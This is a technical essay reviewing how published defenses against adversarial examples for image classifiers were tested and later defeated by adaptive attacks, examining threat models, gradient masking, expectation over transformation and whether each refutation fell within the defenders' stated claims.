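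Replacing 0.1% of the pixels leaves nearly all of the attacker's perturbation in place, so Pixel Deflection must work mainly by disrupting perturbations that are too finely tuned to survive a small change. An attacker who expects the change can look for a perturbation that survives it.

According to the supplement to *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, the defense raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 4.8% to 92.7% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and from 14.1% to 83.7% under the iterative sign method. These figures count only the images that the network classified correctly before any attack. Those made up 76% of the test images, so 92.7% corresponds to about 70% of all the test images.

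Prakash and colleagues left out projected gradient descent (PGD), saying that it does not scale well to large images. This is a strange reason, since the iterative sign method takes nearly the same steps without the random start. The omission probably mattered much less than their decision to attack the classifier without its defense.

"Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection" defines a white-box attacker as one who can see the classifier's weights, which leaves open whether that attacker also knows about the deflection. But the paper criticizes earlier defenses because attackers can easily get around them by "differentiating through them", and it presents its own defense as non-differentiable. That argument is about an attacker who knows the defense and tries to defeat it, and the experiments did not include such an attacker.

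### Training a network to remove the perturbation

The other defense puts a second neural network in front of the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained this network to predict the attacker's perturbation, which the defense then subtracts from the image.

The denoiser was first trained to make the cleaned image x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel. With perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels, this cut the average error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

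Liao and colleagues explain that the classifier amplifies whatever noise remains. If each of ten layers enlarged an error by half, it would end up about 58 times as large. They therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's responses instead of the pixels, by minimizing

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where f_l is the output of a layer near the end of the classifier, or the logits themselves. This is the "high-level representation" in the name. The resulting defense won first place in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference.

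The denoiser learned from 210,000 adversarial images, which Liao and colleagues had made by attacking three networks with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. For the white-box test they used the same two kinds of attack on one of the same networks, Inception v3. For the black-box test they attacked Inception v4, which had played no part in training. (They also ran a stronger transfer attack, Liao and colleagues report in their supplement, using five networks together.)

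The "white-box" images therefore came from an attacker who had the classifier but ignored the denoiser. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks" under Carlini and Wagner's definition. In the abstract, it claims without this qualification that the defense gives more robustness to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks".

### Why the attackers tested with full knowledge

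In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018), Athalye and Carlini attacked both defenses with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Both teams had released code and trained models, so nobody had to argue about whether a reimplementation was faithful.

| Defense | Attack | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Deflection | PGD, with BPDA for the pixel replacement | 0% | 97% |
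| Guided denoiser | PGD through denoiser and classifier | 0% | 100% |

Because Pixel Deflection is random, Athalye and Carlini counted a targeted attack as successful only if the defended classifier gave the chosen label nine times out of ten. The denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients and no randomness, so unmodified PGD worked once they ran it on the whole system. Liao and colleagues, who proposed the denoiser, had criticized gradient-masking defenses for only making white-box adversarial examples harder to construct, but their own defense did not make them harder to construct.

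Athalye and Carlini call their budget of 4/255 stricter than any in the original papers. That is slightly wrong for the denoiser, which Liao and colleagues had tested at 4/255 and 16/255, but the budget is still within their limits.

In their note, Athalye and Carlini quote the footnote about oblivious attacks and explain why they set that threat model aside. Carlini and Wagner had meant the oblivious attacker only as a minimal test, which many published schemes already pass. Athalye and Carlini add that even a black-box attacker may know which defense the target uses and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defenses that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones too.

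These are good reasons to want a stronger claim from Liao and colleagues, but, as with image quilting, they don't show that the narrower claim in the footnote was false. The 0% result does refute the abstract as most readers would understand it, and the abstract is to blame for that misunderstanding.

The case against Pixel Deflection is stronger because the paper itself raised the possibility of an informed attacker and offered non-differentiability as protection. An attack using an approximate gradient showed that non-differentiability provided very little protection. The paper's accuracy figures for the original six attacks remain valid.

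Athalye and Carlini thank Aaditya Prakash and Fangzhou Liao for discussing the defenses, and record no objection from either.

### Ensemble adversarial training claimed less

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner excluded one defense, ensemble adversarial training, from their study of the ICLR 2018 defenses because it claimed only black-box robustness. Florian Tramèr, who later led the study of thirteen broken defenses, had proposed the method with others a year earlier.

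*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) begins with a flaw in ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet. To save time, researchers made the training examples with a single gradient step. A network can do well on such examples either by becoming robust or because its loss curves so sharply around each image that a single step goes the wrong way. An Inception v3 model trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images when the attacker used the model's own gradient, but 36.3% when the attacker transferred adversarial images made on Inception v4, which is a sign of masked gradients.

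Their remedy was to add training examples made on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those examples, because its weights don't affect them. They tested the defense mainly with transfer attacks from networks not used in training, and claimed "strong robustness to black-box attacks". They called white-box security the stronger notion and the ideal, but considered black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed systems. They also proved a bound on the error under a future black-box attack, provided the attack is not "much stronger" on average than those used in training.

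Guo and colleagues nevertheless compared their transformations with this defense by attacking the released model directly. With an average normalized L2 change of 0.06, the model kept 69.15% accuracy under the single-step sign method, 5.07% under the iterative version and 1.84% under DeepFool. Their three transformations kept between 34.54% and 44.92% under DeepFool, which they described as 18 to 24 times more robust.

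The two defenses in that comparison faced different attackers. An attacker with the weights of an adversarially trained network has the whole defense, while Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker lacked the transformation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the difference but call it small. It probably accounts for their whole lead, because their strongest transformation left 0% accuracy once an attacker knew about it.

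The 1.84% figure also doesn't refute anything Tramèr and colleagues claimed. DeepFool used the model's weights, which their black-box attacker lacks, and it limits the L2 size of a change, while their threat model limits the L∞ size. The figure is still useful to anyone thinking of deploying the model, because it shows that adversarial examples lie close to almost every image. The protection therefore depends on attackers failing to find them, and hardly any of it is left if the weights leak. This model's weights were already public, because Tramèr and colleagues released the model after it won the first round of the 2017 competition.

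In 2019, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* refuted the claim with a better transfer attack. The translation-invariant attack optimizes one perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of an image, so that the perturbation depends less on the particular network used to make it. Without access to the targets' weights, and with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, it fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average. The eight included networks with ensemble adversarial training and the guided denoiser, three of whose designers co-wrote the attack paper.

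That result falls within the black-box claims of both defenses. It doesn't contradict the theorem about ensemble adversarial training, because the new attack was much stronger than those used in training. But the theorem is of little use if nobody can predict how strong future attacks will be. In a later version of their abstract, Tramèr and colleagues conceded that more elaborate black-box attacks could greatly reduce their models' accuracy.

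### When a black-box claim is reasonable

Many companies let people use a classifier over the internet without giving out its weights. A defense that works only in this situation could still be valuable, and I see nothing wrong with limiting its claims to that situation. If the weights leak, the company can also replace them, though training a new network is expensive.

But a black-box claim should cover attackers who know about the defense. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, compared two attackers on nine defenses, one of them Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). Both train a substitute network, attack it, and transfer the results:

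- The "pure" attacker trains the substitute on the original images and labels, whatever the defense.
- The "adaptive" attacker sends the training images to the defended system and trains on the labels it returns, so that the substitute learns to imitate the classifier and its defense together.

The adaptive attacker's share of the original training data ranged from 1% to 100%. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

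Mahmood and colleagues say that robustness to white-box attackers does not always imply robustness to black-box ones, which is true only if "white-box" means gradient attacks. Their adaptive attacker is only partly adaptive in the sense used here, because it adjusts its substitute model to each defense but follows the same procedure for all nine defenses. A low success rate might therefore still reflect a poor choice of attack.

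Chawin Sitawarin, David Wagner and others chose a narrower threat model for *PubDef* (2023), a defense against transfer attacks from publicly available networks. They tested it with 24 such networks and 11 attack methods. The threat model excludes attackers who train a private substitute network, which is a serious limitation, but it is easy to tell whether a given attack falls within it.

### Misleading an attacker who sends queries

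Two defenses from 2026 deal with attackers who query the target and see a score for every label. The attacker tries a small change and keeps it if the margin, the original top label's score minus the highest other score, has fallen. When the margin drops below zero, the label changes. Both defenses alter the scores the attacker sees without changing the winning label.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, first attacked an earlier defense of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). Its linear version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. For a true margin L it displays

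2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the displayed margin rise and discards the change. An attacker who knows about the defense can keep the changes that raise the displayed margin. A later version uses a wavy curve to mislead attackers in both directions, so Fu and colleagues wrote an attack that switches direction whenever it gets stuck.

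Dashed Line Defense divides each interval into narrow bands that alternate between high and low displayed values. With τ = 6 and its usual settings, a true margin of 4 is displayed as either 4.6 or 0.6, depending on its band. An attacker who reaches a displayed margin of 0.6 gets stuck, because a true margin of 3 would be displayed as 3.9 or 0.9, and both look worse.

They tested four versions of Square Attack, a standard query attack that changes square patches of an image. Each had 2,500 queries per image and an L∞ budget of 0.05. One network, RegNet-Y, kept the following accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly before the attack:

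| Attacker's rule | No defense | AAA, linear | AAA, wavy | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Sometimes accept a worse image | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accept worse images less often over time | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |

This is a much better test than running only the first row, where the linear version of AAA looks best. Fu and colleagues overstate the 66.3% by calling it a "global Nash equilibrium", the result when attacker and defender both play as well as possible. It is the lowest of four averages, and a fifth rule might do better. An attacker could also divide the queries among several rules and keep whichever worked on each image.

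A more basic problem is that the defense never changes a label, so every adversarial example for the unprotected network still works on the protected one. Fu and colleagues state that the defense does not hinder attackers who use only the labels, and they place such attacks outside its scope. But anyone who receives the scores also learns the label and can attack using that alone. The claim therefore restricts the attackers' method rather than their access, since it covers only those who choose to rely on the scores. The defense can still force attackers to use slower methods, which helps if the service can limit queries.

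The same applies to Gradient Confusion, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. For each query, it searches for altered probabilities that would point the attacker's estimated gradient away from the true one, while keeping the predicted label and limiting the total change. It uses no randomness, so repeating a query and averaging the answers does not reveal the original probabilities.

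Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image and tried two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. The first averages ten answers to each query, as in expectation over transformation, and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The second, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.12%. Javeri and colleagues report the larger figure as the worst case. AAA's worst case was 40.53%.

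The ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.83% of images with the same network and defense. If the adaptive tests used the same L∞ budget, as seems likely, the worst-case success rate is at least 33.83%, and both adaptive attacks were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve. This is expected for the averaging attack, because ten identical answers contain no more information than one, so the attacker wastes nine of every ten queries.

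Their measurements also suggest that a better attack is possible. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction the defense revealed differed from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. A small step in a direction 28° off still makes about 88% of the progress of a step in the true direction (cos 28° ≈ 0.88). Their argument that the defense slows gradient estimation requires the two directions to be more than 90° apart.

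## Random resizing and diffusion purification: attacks dismissed as too costly

Some defenders accept that attackers may know how a defense works but expect an attack on the whole system to need too much computation. The defenders in this section did not include a limit on computation in their threat models, so their expectation was a prediction that other researchers could test by running the attack.

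### 12,528 ways to resize and pad an image

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put two random steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a 299 × 299 image to r × r pixels, with r drawn at random from 299 to 330. The second places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros.

An image of width r can start in any of 332 − r columns and any of 332 − r rows, so it has (332 − r)² possible positions. That makes 2² = 4 positions at size 330 and 33² = 1,089 at size 299. Over all sizes, the number of patterns is

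2² + 3² + … + 33² = (33 × 34 × 67) / 6 − 1 = 12,528

The defense needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. Four networks were tested on clean images that all four had classified correctly, and after the random steps they still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of them correctly.

Xie and colleagues expected small random shifts to spoil the closely fitted perturbations of iterative attacks. They tested three attackers. One didn't know about the random steps. The other two knew the range of sizes and positions but not which pattern the defense would draw. Inception-v3 with the defense kept the following accuracy:

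| Attacker | Single gradient step, ε = 10 levels | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the random steps | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| Attacks one fixed pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| Attacks 21 fixed patterns together | 32.8% | 62.9% |

The attack worked much better with 21 patterns than with one, which suggests trying more. Xie and colleagues agreed that the strongest attacker would consider all the patterns, but called this "computationally impossible". They wrote that fooling all 12,528 patterns at once would take an extremely long time and "may not even converge".

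### Why a few random patterns per step are enough

Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the gradient averaged over all the patterns, but the attacker can estimate that average from a sample. With n random patterns, the typical error of the estimate is σ/√n, where σ measures how much the gradients differ from pattern to pattern. The error doesn't depend directly on the total number of patterns, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

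The attacker draws new patterns at every step, so the errors in the gradient estimates differ and partly cancel. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten patterns per step needs 10,000 gradients, fewer than the 12,528 needed for a single step that uses every pattern.

Drawing new patterns also solves a problem with the 21-pattern attack. Athalye and colleagues found that it overfits, meaning its perturbations work on those 21 patterns but fail on others. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows the same effect. They cut the defense down to four padding positions, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on three of them, and tested the images on the fourth, where accuracy was 70.2%. They took this as evidence that padding works, but an attacker who knows there are four positions would use all four.

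Using EOT with an L∞ budget of 0.031, Athalye and colleagues cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and made it assign every image the randomly chosen wrong label they were targeting. The 32.8% was measured under a larger budget of 10 levels out of 255, or about 0.039.

The attack stayed within the threat model because it used only the distribution of patterns, which Xie and colleagues had allowed their stronger attackers to know. It refutes their claim that randomization is very effective against both single-step and iterative attacks. Their best model, which added the random steps to a network trained with ensemble adversarial training, placed second among 107 entries in the 2017 NIPS competition and kept at least 86.1% accuracy under the 21-pattern attacks. Athalye and colleagues report no attack on that combination. They thank Cihang Xie for discussing the defense and mention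 no objection from him.

### How many tries the attacker gets

A randomized classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so researchers have to decide what counts as a success. The simplest measure of robust accuracy is the average of 1 − q over the test images, where q is the probability that the defended classifier mislabels a given adversarial image on one run.

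For random resizing, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. This strict rule favors the defender, because an image that fools the classifier 90% of the time (q = 0.9) passes the test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For stochastic activation pruning, the same rule raised the measured accuracy under attack from 0% by the ordinary count to somewhere below 10%.

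Real attackers may be able to submit the same image repeatedly and need only one success. Their chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. Average accuracy doesn't show how much repeated tries help the attacker. For example, two defenses can both have 50% robust accuracy on a single try. If every adversarial image fools the first defense half the time, ten tries reduce its accuracy to 0.1%. If half the images always fool the second defense and the rest never do, its accuracy stays at 50%. A paper on a randomized defense should therefore report how often each image fools the defense, or at least the accuracy after several tries.

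The defender could derive the random values from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker could then change one pixel by one intensity level to get new random values.

Whether retries should count depends on the system. A phone that locks after five failed attempts allows only five, while a website that accepts uploads all day allows thousands. A defense paper should state how many attempts an attacker gets. It should also apply the same rule to clean images, because random steps sometimes cause errors without any attack.

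### PixelDefend and the ten-hour attack

*PixelDefend* (2017), by Song, Nowozin and colleagues, starts from the idea that a good model of natural images assigns adversarial images a low probability. It uses PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image one colour value at a time and gives a probability for each of the 256 levels the next value could have. On CIFAR-10, the defense replaces each value with the most probable level within 16 levels of the original, then passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

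A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each replacement depends on the earlier ones. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to work backward through the whole chain.

Song and colleagues used "white-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights, and the attacks in their main tests ignored PixelDefend's cleaning step. With pixel changes of up to 8 levels, an ordinary network with PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks. They also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the images unchanged. It took about ten hours to run on 100 images with one graphics card and never fooled the system.

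They gave two more reasons to think such adversarial examples are hard to find. PixelCNN's probabilities are difficult to optimize with gradients, and the changes that make an image more probable have little to do with those that fool the classifier. Still, they promised to release their code and wrote that they looked forward to attacks from other researchers.

Ten hours for 100 images is six minutes per image, and many attackers could spend that long. The vanishing gradients were the real obstacle, and Athalye and colleagues avoided them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA still requires running PixelDefend forward at every step. Cleaning 100 images at each of 100 steps takes about 46 minutes at the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues report.

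The other two reasons matter less than they seem to, because the attacker only needs the classifier to misclassify PixelDefend's output and doesn't have to make an image more probable.

The attack cut accuracy from 46% to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of PixelCNN because a trained copy was available, so the defense they attacked was very similar to the original but not identical. The 46% figure still holds for attackers who ignore the cleaning step, but the prediction that end-to-end adversarial examples are hard to find was wrong. Song and colleagues had invited this test, so they had little basis for objecting that it violated their threat model.

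They had claimed a higher figure of 70% for PixelDefend on a network trained with single-step adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues instead tested PixelDefend with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and found that PixelDefend added nothing. The 70% figure has therefore not been directly refuted. But the network with single-step training had 0% accuracy on its own under the strongest attack at this budget, so the combination's accuracy depended almost entirely on PixelDefend.

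### Drowning a perturbation in noise

Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images, in a defense they call DiffPure:

1. Mix the input x with random noise z to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps until the noise is gone, and classify the result.

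The noise is supposed to be strong enough to hide the attacker's perturbation but weak enough to leave large shapes visible, so that the model can restore the picture without the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues ran a tenth of the full noising process. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale colour values to between −1 and 1, and on that scale a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise on a typical value is therefore about five times as large as the perturbation.

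Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images get closer as the noise increases, but not that they become close enough after a tenth of the process. In the linear model from the thermometer encoding example, with 3,072 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a perturbation of 0.06 can change the output by about 18 (3,072 × 0.1 × 0.06). The random effects of the noise mostly cancel, so it typically changes the output by only about 1.8 (√3,072 × 0.1 × 0.32). The noise therefore doesn't mask the perturbation in this model, and the denoising would have to remove it.

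Nie and colleagues knew that a serious attack had to go through the whole defense, and they criticized earlier work for avoiding the full gradient. Computing that gradient exactly is difficult because the usual method stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps in 40 gigabytes of memory.

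Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and gets the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The method recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. In theory this gives the full gradient, but in practice the solver introduces numerical errors.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, over 5 percentage points more than the best comparable network with adversarial training. Song and colleagues had dismissed the computationally demanding attack, whereas the DiffPure paper ran a version that needed less computation and relied on the result.

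### Better gradients for the same defense

Lee and Kim tried a simpler way to save memory. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few long steps instead of many short ones, so they computed gradients through a shortened process and tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defense. This is BPDA with a much better approximation of the defense than the identity function.

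In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), Du, Hill and Cai compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. They save only the image and the random noise at each denoising step, then recompute the steps one at a time while working backward. This requires more computation, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

All the attacks in this table used CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 random draws per step:

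| Tested by | Attack | Source of the gradient | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | shortened process | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | adaptive-step PGD | exact | 45.69% |

Changing only the source of the gradient lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than 27 percentage points. Attacks using the exact gradient were hardly stronger than those using the gradient of a shortened process, so the memory problem mostly no longer mattered by 2023. Robust accuracy also depended on the choice of attack, and in Lee and Kim's tests it was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under projected gradient descent (PGD).

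These results refute the 70.64% claim under DiffPure's stated threat model. Two of DiffPure's other claims held up much better against Lee and Kim's attack. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, compared with the reported 78.58%. On ImageNet at 4/255, they measured 38.71%, compared with the reported 40.93%, though they used only 20 attack steps.

Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure strengthens adversarially trained networks, but one such network kept 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% with diffusion purification in front of it.

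Lee and Kim also found that BPDA with simple stand-ins tests these defenses poorly. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy against it. GDMP, another diffusion defense, kept 75.59%, but only 24.06% when attacked using the shortened process. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers the explanation that the identity function is a reasonable stand-in for JPEG compression and blurring, which leave an image nearly unchanged, but not for a diffusion model, which noticeably alters even clean images.

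When Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 runs of DiffPure, accuracy on clean images rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, but accuracy under their attack fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging makes the more likely answer almost certain, which helps the defender on images where q is below one half and hurts where it is above.

They also warn attackers against stopping at the classifier's first wrong answer. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and tests the image once after each, and the classifier errs 3% of the time whatever the attacker does. The attack will appear to succeed on 95% of images even though it has no effect. That figure would be right for an attacker allowed 100 tries but too high for one allowed a single try. Du and colleagues save the final image and test it again with new random draws. When they reran an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), with this kind of check,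 DiffPure kept 55.49% accuracy, compared with the 46.88% that *DiffAttack* reported.

It is uncertain how much of the remaining accuracy comes from removing the perturbations. In Nie and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they made the denoising steps deterministic. They concluded that randomness makes the defense more robust, but part of the difference may come from randomness weakening their attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these defenses rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove perturbations. Its evidence comes from a "deterministic white-box" setting, which is useful for diagnosis but gives the attacker more than the usual white-box rules allow.

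### DiffBreak and a different kind of change

A later attack, DiffBreak by Kassis and colleagues, does more damage. In *TARO*'s (2026) tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 random draws, DiffBreak's low-frequency attack cut the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. The attack makes smooth, broad changes that look natural and are hard for a denoiser to recognize as noise. It limits these changes by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a standard norm.

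The 0.0% result therefore doesn't refute DiffPure's figures for L∞ or L2 budgets. But Nie and colleagues also claimed that purification makes no assumptions about the form of an attack and "can defend pre-existing classifiers against unseen threats". DiffBreak is an unseen threat in that sense, so the result counts against the broader claim, at least for the version tested.

Researchers still disagree about how much computation a test should use. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion defense, cites the computational demands of full gradients and calls Lee and Kim's shortened process the most precise approximation. *ADBM* (2024) had already used checkpointing with many random draws, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its defense with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws.

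Even an attack with exact gradients can make a defense look more robust than it is if the attack stops too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, and runs an attack with exact gradients through every denoising step. Continuing the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. Retesting the attacked pages with 32 new random draws changed the main results by at most 2.6 points, so in this case the number of attack steps mattered more than the random draws.

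### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a much cheaper randomized defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then score every label, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

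1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer wins just by using large numbers.
2. Subtract from each label's scores the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. Rank the labels by their third-highest remaining score, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the answer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had encouraging evidence for their defense. Its accuracy stayed high under AutoAttack, and optimizing a blank image for "cat" produced cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

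Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the released code and found that the gradients were badly masked. A test designed to check the original attack gave it a classifier with an adversarial example near every image, and the attack found only 60% of them. They then built a stronger attack in stages, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

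| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images per dataset and ten runs of each test. They refute the robustness claim for the released version. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher figures for larger models, including 72% on CIFAR-10, but had not released those models, so nobody else could attack them directly.

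The final PGD attack used up to 400 steps with 100 random draws per step, or 40,000 gradients per image. That is more than three times the number of patterns that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible to cover, though the attack was on a different network and smaller images.

Zhang and colleagues' second attack starts with three times the allowed perturbation budget and shrinks it in stages to the limit of 8/255. This is legitimate because the final image respects the limit. In the first version of their report, however, the attack measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could reach ten times the limit.

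Fort found the mistake, and his objection was correct because those images lay far outside the threat model and so did not refute the defense's claims. Zhang and colleagues thanked him, corrected the attack and their claims, and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The corrected PGD attack now saves its final images to disk, and a separate program tests them on the original defense.

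## Adversarial logit pairing: the same perturbation limit with more attack steps

The attacks on random resizing and diffusion purification needed better ways of computing gradients. Other researchers defeated adversarial logit pairing by running projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack its designers had also used, for more steps. The designers replied that the attackers had tested a different network from theirs, but didn't object that the longer attack violated their threat model.

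### Matching the logits of clean and attacked images

Kannan and colleagues wanted adversarial training to work on ImageNet, where earlier defenses had failed almost completely against attacks with many steps. Adversarial training teaches a network to give a clean image and its attacked version the same label, but doesn't tell it that the two are versions of one picture. Kannan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differences between their logits. For m clean images x_i and their attacked versions x̃_i, training minimizes

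J + λ · (1/m) Σ L( f(x_i), f(x̃_i) )

J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, L measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 8, 2 and 1 on a clean picture of a cat, and 5, 4 and 1 after an attack. The network classifies the picture as "cat" both times. If L is the squared distance, the penalty is still 3² + 2² + 0² = 13, so training continues to pull the two sets of logits together.

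A network can reduce this penalty by responding less to the attacker's changes, as its designers intended. It can also reduce the penalty by making harmful changes harder for the training attack to find, because the network then responds to x̃_i almost as it does to x_i. The second outcome is gradient masking, and a test that resembles the training attack won't reveal it.

Kannan and colleagues stated their threat model clearly. It covered white-box attackers who make changes of limited L∞ size, with no limit on computation. Their main ImageNet result was for an Inception v3 network under targeted attacks, with these maximum settings:

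- a total change of 16/255 to each colour value
- a change of 2/255 per step
- ten steps

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported that its defense had 27.9% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 3.9% for its own adversarial training without the pairing penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier method. The defense's accuracy on clean images was 72%. The paper warned that others could develop attacks against the defense.

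Ten steps is very few for an attack that starts from a random point. Suppose the most damaging change to a colour value is to raise it by the full 16 levels, and the random start puts it anywhere from 16 levels below the original to 16 above. Ten steps of two levels each can raise the value by only 20 levels, so the three-eighths of starting values that are more than 4 levels below the original can't reach the target.

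They justified using only targeted attacks by citing Athalye and colleagues, who had recommended such attacks for ImageNet. But that advice was for people attacking a defense, and the same passage adds that showing robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender.

### From ten steps to a thousand

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) kept the perturbation limit of 16/255, the white-box access and the targeted goal. They used the code and an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released test ran 20 attack steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped making progress.

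Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the randomly chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. Engstrom and colleagues don't break these results down by number of steps, but they plotted the attack's progress on single images. The attack took longer on the network with logit pairing than on an ordinary one, and still succeeded. At the full budget, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

They also plotted the loss around test images. With logit pairing, the loss surface was sometimes bumpier and lower near the original image, so gradient-based attacks made slower progress at first. This fits the idea that training had partly made adversarial examples harder to find instead of removing them.

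An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks, so this result can't refute their claim, and Engstrom and colleagues reported it separately for that reason. The targeted attack was fully within the threat model. The defenders used ten steps in their own tests, but their definition of the attacker doesn't mention that number.

### A reply about unreleased models

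According to Engstrom and colleagues, the defenders acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The defenders were still investigating those models when the attack appeared.

According to the notes on their code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the attackers tested a ResNet-v2-50 for 64 × 64 pixel images, while the paper's ImageNet results are for an Inception v3 and a ResNet-101. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the tested network learned its labels from clean images alone and used attacked images only in the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

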